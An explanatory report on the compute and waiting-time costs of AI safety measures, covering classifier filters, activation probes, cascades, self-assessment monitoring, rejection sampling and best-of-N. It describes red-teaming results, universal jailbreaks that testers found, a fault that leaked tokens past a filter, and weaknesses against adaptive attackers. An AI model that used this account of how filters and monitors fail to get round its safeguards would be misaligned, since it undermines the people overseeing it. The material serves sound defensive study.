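# Filtering AI Answers or Steering Them as They Are Written: Compute Cost and Waiting Time

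## Where safety can act while a model writes, and how its cost is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Companies that offer LLMs to the public want them to answer nearly everything but withhold a small class of harmful content, such as working instructions for a weapon. They can do this in three broad ways, which can be combined. A filter is a separate classifier that can check the prompt or the answer and block it, after which the service may let the model try again. Steering changes which words the model may choose while it writes. Training changes the model itself, so that it avoids harmful content with no added component at run time.

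These safety measures use computing power, make people wait, and lead the service to turn away some harmless requests. The computing power and waiting time depend on how a model produces an answer.

### From prompt to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word, so 500 tokens make roughly 375 words.

*An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes the two phases of work on a request. In the first, prefill, the server runs the whole prompt through the network in a single pass. At each layer, the network computes a key and a value for every token, two sets of numbers that attention uses when the network processes later tokens. The server stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. In the second phase, decoding, each step runs the network on one new token,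 adds that token's keys and values to the cache, reads the entire cache and predicts the next token. Without the cache, the server would have to reprocess the full text for every token it added.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. *Stream2LLM* (2026) gives its size as

2 × layers × tokens × model width × (key-value heads ÷ attention heads) × bytes per number.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is a small model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads. At two bytes per number, its key-value cache takes up about 4 GB for one request of 32,000 tokens. In a conversation, the server can keep the cache from earlier turns so that only new text goes through prefill, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains.

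Prefill can process all the prompt's tokens at once because they already exist, but decoding has to produce tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it. A network can therefore read 500 tokens much faster than it can write them, which matters for any safety component that only has to read.

### Four places to intervene

Safety can act earliest in the weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. A developer changes them before anyone uses the model, and each decoding step then takes the same amount of computation as before.

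The next place safety can act is the individual token. Each decoding step produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the server turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Software can change the scores just before the pick, or change the activations (the intermediate values inside the network) that produce them. The server repeats this extra work at every step, so 500 times for a 500-token answer.

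A filter can also read the partial answer at intervals while the model is writing, and can stop it before it finishes. Alternatively, a filter can wait for the finished answer, read it once, and release or block it. The same kind of filter can read the prompt before the model writes anything.

*Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposed common definitions for measuring the delay that safety checks add. Its definitions are careful, but the draft lapsed in July 2026 and counts only as work in progress. Checks on the prompt add to the wait for the first token, and checks on the output add to the total response time. To find the overhead, a tester runs the system with the checks on and again with them off.

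Gaikwad also separates the bare model engine from the application gateway, which includes authentication, input checks and output filtering. Speeds measured at the engine exclude the filter, so they can appear to contradict speeds measured at the gateway even when both are correct.

### Measuring the wait

Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. It covers the network, any queue, and prefill. When a service sends the answer all at once instead of streaming it token by token, the time to first token equals the total time. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that:

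time per output token = (total time − time to first token) ÷ (number of output tokens − 1).

The subtraction of one is there because the first measure has already counted the first token.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, the first token appears after 0.4 seconds, and each further token takes 20 milliseconds. The full answer takes 0.4 + 499 × 0.02 seconds, or about 10.4 seconds. If a filter starts after the last token and needs 0.1 seconds to check the finished text, the total becomes 10.5 seconds, about 1% more.

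Waiting times vary, so measuring one answer is not enough to judge a service. Percentiles describe the spread. Half of all requests take no longer than the 50th percentile, or median, and 99% take no longer than the 99th. Tail latency is the waiting time at the slow end, usually the 95th or 99th percentile. An average can hide it almost completely. If 99 of 100 answers take 10.4 seconds and the last one takes a minute, the average is still only 10.9 seconds. Tail latency is also harder to measure than an average. Gaikwad asks for at least 1,000 samples before anyone reports a 99th percentile, so a test of a few hundred prompts cannot support one.

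Slow cases have several causes. A short request may sit in a queue behind a long one. A server short of memory may evict a half-finished request, discard its cache, and later recompute everything up to that point. The most common cause is heavy load. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, a page on a new benchmark for online AI services, warns that latency always rises sharply as utilization peaks.

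### Why computing cost and waiting time are different quantities

Throughput is the number of tokens a system produces per second for all its users together. Raising throughput usually makes the system slower for each user because of how decoding uses the hardware.

At every decoding step, the graphics processor (GPU) has to read the model's weights from memory. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates how long this takes for a model with 7 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100. The weights take up 14 GB and the chip can read 2,039 GB per second, so each step takes at least about 7 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 145 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000 tokens per second, so with one user they spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

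Batching uses that idle capacity by running one decoding step for many users at once, fetching the weights only once for all of them. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that making the decoding batch 32 times larger makes each step take only 2.32 times as long, averaged over a 32,000-token response to an 8,000-token prompt. Throughput is the batch size divided by the time between tokens (*GPU-to-Grid*, 2026), so it rises almost 14-fold. Each user waits more than twice as long per token, but the GPU time used per token falls to about 7% of what it was.

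Larger batches raise throughput only up to a point. *SLIM* (2026) tested four models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters with batch limits from 1 to 512. Throughput at first grew almost in proportion to batch size, then levelled off well before memory was full, while latency kept rising. Memory also limits batch size, because each user in the batch needs a separate KV cache.

Modern servers also let requests join and leave the batch at each step, a practice called continuous batching. Requests don't wait for a batch to fill, but the speed of each answer depends on the other requests on the server. For example, a single long prompt can occupy a whole GPU during prefill.

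For safety components, this means measuring GPU time separately from the delay before the user gets the text. A filter on its own chip may add 0.1 seconds to the wait without using any of the main model's GPU time. Extra arithmetic inside each decoding step may add almost no delay when the batch is small and the arithmetic units have spare capacity, but on a full server it takes up time that could be used to generate other users' tokens. A reported overhead of "5%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to GPU time or waiting time, and how busy the machine was.

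### What counts as fast enough

MLPerf Inference, a benchmark suite run by the industry consortium MLCommons, offers a public reference. Its server scenario sends requests at random moments, as real users would, and a result counts only if the system stays within set latency limits at the 99th percentile. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, MLCommons (2026) set those limits at 3 seconds to the first token and 80 milliseconds per output token. In the speed test, the model summarizes health articles, with prompts averaging 5,000 tokens and answers averaging 1,250. The latest round, v6.1, kept both limits. Rißka covered its results in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* on 17 September 2026.

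Operators of commercial chat services often aim for a shorter wait for the first token. The last column below applies each pair of values to a 500-token answer.

| | Time to first token | Time per output token | 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.4 s | 20 ms | 10.4 s |
| Usual chat targets, per *Human-Less LLM Serving* | 0.5–2 s | 50–100 ms | 25–52 s |
| MLPerf server limits, GPT-OSS 120B | 3 s | 80 ms | 43 s |

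The example's speed of 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second, is fast by these standards but not unrealistic. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* lists results at that speed for the same OpenAI model on an AMD chip.

Responding faster to each user can take more GPU time per token, as results for DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, show. NVIDIA lists three results from a preview of its 72-GPU Vera Rubin system. With no latency limit, the system produced 1,183,327 tokens per second. Under limits of 2 seconds and 80 milliseconds, it produced 1,175,890, about 0.6% less. Under limits of 1.5 seconds and 15 milliseconds, it produced 652,750, so each token took 1.8 times as much GPU time as with no limit. Throughput fell this much even though MLCommons permits speculative decoding under the tighter limits, a technique in which a small add-on drafts several tokens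 and the main model checks them together.

A slow safety check can thus indirectly increase the computing a service needs. If the check takes up part of the response time promised to users, the operator may have to run smaller batches to make up for the delay.

### Two kinds of error, and what to divide them by

A filter can block harmless content, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose (a false positive), or let harmful content through (a false negative). Most filters score content and block whatever scores above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless content.

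Rates with similar names can have different denominators. Gaikwad defines the false refusal rate as the share of *benign requests* that a system wrongly refuses, and the policy violation rate as the share of *all responses* that break the rules. A poor filter can still have a low policy violation rate. If only one answer in 1,000 would be harmful and the filter misses half of those, the policy violation rate is 0.05%, while the false negative rate, the share of harmful answers that the filter misses, is 50%.

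Sessions add a further complication. A person rarely sends just one request, and one task given to an AI agent can trigger dozens of calls to the model. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and a session contains 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

So "1% of requests" and "18% of sessions" can describe the same filter. The 18% figure rests on the strong assumption that blocks are independent of one another. The nurse who trips the filter once will probably trip it again, while someone asking for recipes never will. The share of sessions with a block could be anywhere from 1%, if every request in the affected sessions is blocked, to 20%, if no session has more than one block. To find where a service falls in that range, an operator has to count the affected sessions directly.

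Errors also add up when a check runs at every token. If the check misfired on one token in 10,000 and its errors were independent, it would disturb about 5% of 500-token answers.

Repetition also helps an attacker. If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The same formula applies to waiting time. If one answer in 100 is very slow, about 18% of 20-request sessions will include at least one.

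## The case for filtering: a separate classifier checks the answer

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but that training sometimes fails. People who build filters argue that a separate classifier is the best way to catch the failures. A developer can retrain a filter without touching the model, so a new rule about chemical weapons can't make the model worse at anything else. A filter also makes different mistakes from the model, so a request that gets past one may not get past the other. The operator can measure and adjust the filter's threshold. The main objection used to be the extra compute, but filter builders now say that a good filter needs almost none.

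Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has published detailed figures on its own filters.

### Anthropic's 2025 filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write example requests and answers. The team translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples for variety, then trained the filters on them. When a new danger appears, the team can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the filters without changing the main model.

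Anthropic fine-tuned two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One read the prompt. The other read the answer as it appeared and, after every token, estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed the threshold, the service stopped the answer there. (Whether the user has already seen the earlier tokens depends on how the service releases text, and some services let the model try again after a block.)

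The claim about different mistakes has good support. The team tested the system on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Claude's training alone blocked 14% of them, and the system with filters blocked more than 95%. The team had kept only jailbreaks that worked on a model without safety training, so the 14% doesn't describe ordinary harmful requests. A second test used prompts from people Anthropic paid to attack an earlier prototype. Safety training lowered the share of successful attacks only from about 16% to 14%. Adding a prompt classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an answer classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%.

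A classifier's threshold strongly affects how much it refuses, and trained-in avoidance has no comparable setting. Anthropic set the prototype's threshold for maximum safety, and the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on the Claude.ai website, far too much for a real product. An improved version with the same constitution, recalibrated thresholds and a greatly expanded list of permitted content refused about 1.74%. To choose thresholds, the team decided which false positive rates it would accept on public datasets, then took the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

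Attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a domain. One apparent success was due to a software fault that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty program had found one universal jailbreak.

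Sharma and colleagues tested a version of their filter that covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on the cost per input and output token.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this design, in which two classifiers work separately, can miss harm that shows only when the prompt and the answer are read together.

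The solution was an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads both the prompt and the answer. It reads the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. Caching limits the compute this takes, but the exchange classifier still used about 50% more compute than the older pair of filters, because it read the answers with a Haiku-sized model instead of a smaller one.

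The team compared systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities. These are methods of attack that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Paid testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by more than half. But at the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced only about four, and the difference between four and two could easily be luck.

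### Putting a small classifier in front of a large one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a capable classifier on all of them wastes computing. In a cascade, a small classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a large one, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm from the small classifier uses a little extra computing but blocks nobody. The operator can therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly everything harmful, even though it is less capable.

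In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost per exchange is

⅓ + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.433 units,

and the small classifier's share is 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or 77%.

The cascade therefore uses 43% of the compute that the large classifier would use on all traffic. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute, so replacing it with a check that needs no extra compute would save most of the total. Halving the large classifier's compute would save only about 12%.

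The large classifier was a newer model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and it used about a third as much compute as the earlier exchange classifier. With the cascade added, the whole system used 5.4 times less compute than that exchange classifier.

### Replacing the small classifier with a probe

A probe comes close to being that free replacement. As the main model processes each token, it computes thousands of activations at every layer and normally discards most of them afterwards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

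score = (weights · activations) + constant.

The score is a logit, which converts to a probability of harm. Zero means 50%, positive scores mean harm is more likely than not, and negative scores mean the opposite.

Each activation takes one multiplication and one addition. Cunningham and colleagues worked out the total for a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using 46 layers and a width of 4,096:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

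A separate classifier has to run its own network over the text, which takes roughly two operations per parameter per token. A classifier with 4 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probe. The main model has 27 billion parameters, so it needs about 54 billion. The separate classifier adds about 15% to the arithmetic for each token, compared with 0.0007% for the probe.

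A probe lacks some of the independence that makes filters attractive, because it works only with the activations of the model it was built for. A developer who changes the model has to train a new probe.

### Judging an answer before it is finished

The probe has to score every token as it appears, and a naive version raises too many false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues changed the probe's training in two ways.

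One change was logit smoothing. During training, the score at each token is the average of the raw scores over the last 16 tokens. Suppose the word "cyanide" in a detective story gets a raw score of 8 and the 15 tokens before it get −2 each. The average is (8 − 30) ÷ 16, or about −1.4, which is too low to trigger an alarm. Harmful instructions tend to score high for many tokens in a row, so their average stays high. In deployment, Anthropic uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the server then stores only one number per conversation.

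The other change addressed the labels. Each training example has one label for the entire exchange, even though harm may begin only near the end. Ordinary training penalizes the probe at every token where its score disagrees with the label. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns dangerous, that opening is labeled "harmful" in one and "harmless" in the other, so training pushes the probe's score for the opening towards 50%.

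The weighted loss avoids this by making some tokens count more than others. (The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce.) If *z* is a token's smoothed score, then

weight of a token = exp(*z*) ÷ sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens in the exchange.

The table shows the average penalty under each method for an invented exchange of four tokens with smoothed scores of −4, −4, −4 and +3.

| Label of the exchange | Every token counts equally | Weighted loss |
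|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

The last token, with its score of +3, has 99.7% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the probe has detected it, and the weighted loss barely penalizes the low scores on earlier tokens. If the exchange is harmless, the +3 is a false alarm and the penalty is heavy. This weighting suits a filter on live text, where a single alarm blocks everything after it. The weights always add up to one, so a probe that gives low scores throughout a harmful exchange still gets a large penalty.

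The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. Each change helped, and the probe with both changes worked best. It let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as the classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

### The production system

In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The probe's score still counts after that:

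final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange 2.0 and the classifier gives it −3.0. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the answer goes through. Combining the scores helps only if the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In the team's tests, their rankings of attacks were less alike than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone.

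The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe itself costs almost nothing, the average cost is about 0.055 units per exchange, compared with 0.433 for the cascade of two classifiers. That is a factor of 7.9, in line with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues reported. Their comparison of all four systems, with the number of attempts added, looks like this:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
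|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The cost column compares the filters' compute with one another and excludes the main model's. The production system uses 3.5% as much compute as the older filters. If those filters add 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, the new system adds about 0.8%. Anthropic reports roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

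In this table, the older design refuses 0.073% of queries, but Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38%. Both figures can be right, because they come from different versions of the design and measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals per conversation, in a sample of 5,000, for filters that covered chemical weapons. The 0.073% is the share of queries that a later version, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused in its first week of deployment. A rate per conversation tends to be higher than a rate per query. The thresholds also differed. Anthropic set the later version to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, while the earlier thresholds allowed up to 0.5% extra refusals on WildChat's longer conversations and up to 5% on its single questions. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from each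 difference.

This affects Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87%, which compares 0.05% with 0.38%. The drop from 0.073% is about a third, and the production system refuses more queries than either of the two systems developed just before it. These rates are shares of all queries, and some of the blocked queries were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate should be somewhat lower.

The robustness figures suggest that the newer systems are harder to jailbreak, but they depend on few events. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This combined result is better evidence than any one row, although the test questions and rewards changed along the way. Attackers spent an estimated 1,700 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. No attack in the bounty program for the cascade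 of two classifiers drew fully detailed answers to every question, but experts working outside that program later found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How close to free probes are

Other companies have tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are harder to classify because attackers and defenders ask for similar things. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's best probes made about as few errors as a prompted language model and used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. These probes read only the prompt. Sending the 8% of cases where a probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash led to fewer errors than using either one alone, though the margins of error were wide. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

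Kramár and colleagues also found that a probe can fail badly on text unlike its training data. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones, where a few harmful sentences barely change the average. A redesigned probe used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens and missed only 3% of the long attacks, even though its training data included no long prompts. But the team said its methods did little against attackers who adapt to the filter.

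The compute estimates so far count arithmetic operations, which are a poor predictor of delay on a busy server. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured serving performance at the company Reflection AI. They ran its model Beam-501B-A23B on four Nvidia B300 GPUs with a probe of about 350,000 parameters, and the system held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on one of the four GPUs, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median time to first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

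Moving this tiny probe to a fifth GPU reduced the loss of throughput from 4.8% to 0.6%. But five GPUs were now producing slightly less than four had produced without a probe, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. That drop would be smaller if one extra GPU could score tokens for several servers.

With that much compute, the Beam probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model given a prompt describing the rules, detected 72.7%. The team set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe had the advantage of training on about a million labeled passages from this domain. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did slightly better than the probe when few false positives were allowed.

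### Checking after the reply

In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026), Anthropic described a different kind of check that needs little compute. After each reply, the system gives Claude a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused.

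A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation, but Claude already has it in the KV cache, so it only needs to process the instruction and write a few tokens. Reusing the cache this way adds less than 2% to the compute, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese press report on the method.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so self-assessment could catch more or less than 78% of all harmful conversations.

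Self-assessment can't stop the reply it assesses, because it starts only after the reply is complete. A 1% false positive rate would also be far too high for automatic blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and self-assessment catches 78% of those, it would correctly flag 780 in a million conversations and wrongly flag about 10,000. About 7% of the flags would be right. The flags can still help human reviewers, who can start with the highest priority scores and look for accounts with many flags.

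凤凰网 reports that Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a live filter, and that it lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers see immediately which attempts a live filter blocks, so they can adjust and try again. They get no such feedback when self-assessment runs in the background. Every night the system groups the flags by customer, and accounts with several serious flags in one day go to Anthropic's safety team.

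Self-assessment has less of the independence that filter builders value, because the same model writes the reply and assesses it. But it improves as the model does. In a test of four model sizes, also at a 1% false positive rate, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%.

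## The case for trying again: sampling until an answer passes

A filter can stop a bad answer, but the user still needs a good one. After a block, a service can show a refusal, or it can have the model write a new answer and filter that too. A rejection loop repeats this until an answer passes:

1. The model writes an answer, choosing each token at random according to its probability.
2. The filter reads the answer.
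3. If the answer passes, the service sends it to the user and stops.
4. If it fails, the service discards it and returns to step 1 with the same prompt, unless it has reached a limit on attempts.

The loop needs some randomness in how the model picks tokens, because a model that always picked the most probable token would write the same blocked answer again. Otherwise, the operator only needs to be able to call the model, not to see or change its weights. The loop's main theoretical advantage is that it removes unacceptable answers while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

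### Acceptable answers keep their original proportions

Suppose that for some prompt the model writes answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), and the filter rejects a share *q* of everything the model writes. For the loop to return an acceptable answer *y* on attempt *k*, the first *k* − 1 attempts must fail and the next must produce *y*. If attempts are independent, the probability is *q*^(*k*−1) × *p*(*y*). Adding this up over all possible attempts gives

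*p*(*y*) × (1 + *q* + *q*² + …) = *p*(*y*) ÷ (1 − *q*).

With a perfect filter and no retry limit, sampling until an answer passes gives exactly the model's own distribution, restricted to acceptable answers. Unacceptable answers have probability zero, and every acceptable answer becomes more likely by the same factor. If the model writes one acceptable answer three times as often as another without the filter, it is also returned three times as often with the filter.

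Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove the same result for a loop they call "rewind-and-repeat". They measure the change in the model's behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over answers from the new distribution. Here the ratio is always 1 ÷ (1 − *q*), so the KL divergence is log(1 ÷ (1 − *q*)). With natural logarithms, that is 0.01 for a rejection rate of 1% and 2.3 for 90%.

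No other method that rules out the same answers can score lower. If *r* is any distribution over acceptable answers only, then

KL(*r*, model) = KL(*r*, loop) + log(1 ÷ (1 − *q*)).

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when *r* is the loop's own distribution. This is the best argument for retrying, because it means that retrying keeps the model's knowledge, tone and variety except where the filter rejects answers.

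Real filters make mistakes, and then the loop returns the model's distribution restricted to whatever passes, including the harmful answers that the filter misses.

### The average number of attempts hides the hard prompts

If the rejection rate is *q*, the chance of *k* rejections in a row is *q*^*k*, and the mean number of attempts is 1 ÷ (1 − *q*). A rejection rate of 1% gives 1.01 attempts on average, 50% gives 2, and 90% gives 10. At 1%, the loop adds about 1% to the compute used to write answers, and it is hard for any form of steering to add less.

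These formulas describe a single prompt, but operators usually measure the rejection rate over all their traffic. Two hypothetical services both reject 1% of first attempts. In one, every prompt has a rejection rate of 1%. In the other, 1% of prompts have a rate of 90% and the rest have a rate of about 0.1%. The table shows the share of requests still unanswered after a given number of attempts.

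| Attempts | Every prompt at 1% | 1% of prompts at 90%, the rest near 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.81% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.59% |
| 20 | practically none | 0.12% |

The mean for the mixed service is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1.001, or only about 1.09 attempts. But 59% of the hard prompts fail their first five attempts, and about 99% of retries go to the hard 1% of prompts. An operator can tell the two services apart by measuring the rejection rate on second attempts, which is 1% when all prompts are alike and 81% in the mixed service.

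Researchers have found the same pattern in benchmark problems that a model attempts repeatedly. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives each problem its own success rate *p*, so the share of problems still unsolved after *k* tries is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that this average can fall slowly, as a power of *k*, even though each problem's chance of failure falls exponentially. This happens when enough problems have success rates near zero. For example, if rejection rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the share of prompts without an answer after *k* tries would be 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). Nine tries would reduce it to 10%, but reaching 1% would take 99 tries.

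If the filter rejects every answer to some prompt, a loop without a limit never ends. With a limit of *R* attempts, the service gives up with probability *q*^*R*. The limit doesn't change the proportions among the answers it releases for that prompt, because each attempt draws from the same distribution.

### Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring answer

A rejection loop returns the first answer that meets a set standard. Best-of-N generates N answers, scores each with a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer), and returns the highest-scoring one. It uses the compute for N answers on every request, even an easy one. The model can write the answers in parallel, so waiting time grows much less than compute.

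The usual formula for its KL divergence follows from ranking. Let *u* be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N answers ranks below *u* only if all N do, which has probability *u*^N, so its density is N × *u*^(N−1). The KL divergence is then log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log *u*. That average is −1/N, which gives

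log N − (N − 1) ÷ N.

The formula gives 1.40 for N = 10 and 4.55 for N = 256, so even a large N shifts the distribution of answers only moderately. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the bad one with probability 1 ÷ 2^N, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 3.6 at N = 100 and keeps growing. The formula is accurate when each answer is very improbable, as most long answers are, but it overstates the change for short answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?"

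Beirami and colleagues also compared best-of-N with the loop by win rate, which is how often the chosen answer outscores a single ordinary one. When individual answers are all improbable, best-of-4 wins 80% of the time with a KL divergence of 0.64. A loop that accepts the top 40% of answers has the same win rate and needs 2.5 attempts on average, but its KL divergence is 0.92. For the same win rate, best-of-N therefore stays closer to the original model, while the loop uses less compute. This is consistent with the earlier proof that the loop makes the smallest possible change, because that proof concerns a yes-or-no rule. When quality is a matter of degree, the loop treats all answers above its threshold alike, whereas best-of-N favours the better ones.

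### How much safety the extra answers add

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, combined helpfulness and safety in a single score. A reward model rates helpfulness, and a cost model rates harm from 0 to 1:

score = reward − λ × max(0, cost − *d*).

An answer whose cost is below the threshold *d* incurs no penalty. Above *d*, the penalty grows with the cost at a rate set by λ. "Certifiable" refers to the guarantee that the chosen answer has a cost of at most *d* + ε if at least one of the N candidates has a cost below *d* and λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. The penalty on any answer above that limit would push its score below the safe candidate's. The proof assumes that the safe candidate's reward isn't negative. If rewards can be as far below zero as above it, λ has to be twice as large.

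The guarantee limits the cost model's score, which isn't the same as actual harm. In another test from the paper, the cost model passed 898 answers by the team's trained model, and human experts judged 56 of them unsafe.

For the best-of-N test, the team generated ten answers to each of 80 prompts and had an expert judge the one with the highest score. Their model gave a safe answer to 76 prompts, against 49 for a model trained with Safe-RLHF, an earlier method. The test had no comparison with a single answer to the same prompts, so it can't show what the other nine contributed. A separate experiment with one answer per prompt gives a rough idea:

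| Share of answers judged safe | One answer | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| Pandit and colleagues' method | 93.6% | 95.0% |

The prompts differed, and with only 80 of them a gap of one or two percentage points means little. Still, the figures suggest that nearly all of the advantage came from training rather than from choosing among ten answers.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, give clearer evidence that extra answers can help. They trained small models to imitate the safety reasoning of larger ones, then drew eight answers to each harmful prompt. For many prompts where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. A retry on such prompts has a good chance of succeeding if something can recognize the safe answers.

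Their selection method needs no reward model. They noticed that when the safety-trained model gave an unsafe answer, its internal activations stayed closer to those of the original model, so they picked the answer for which the two models' activations differed most. Averaged over 42 combinations of models, this lowered attackers' success rates by 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three benchmarks, relative to a single answer. Scores also fell by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test.

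The gain depended on the selection rule. Picking one of the eight answers at random changed almost nothing, but picking the answer with the highest model confidence, a rule that works well in mathematics, raised the attackers' success rates by 46% to 87%.

### Ranking can favour the filter's mistakes

A service can also combine the two methods by filtering the N answers and returning the best one that passes. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, found that this can make a filter's mistakes more damaging. If harmful answers that pass the filter tend to get very high reward scores, a larger N makes it more likely that one of them is returned. For example, if 1% of all candidates are harmful, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, the chance of returning one is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for N = 100.

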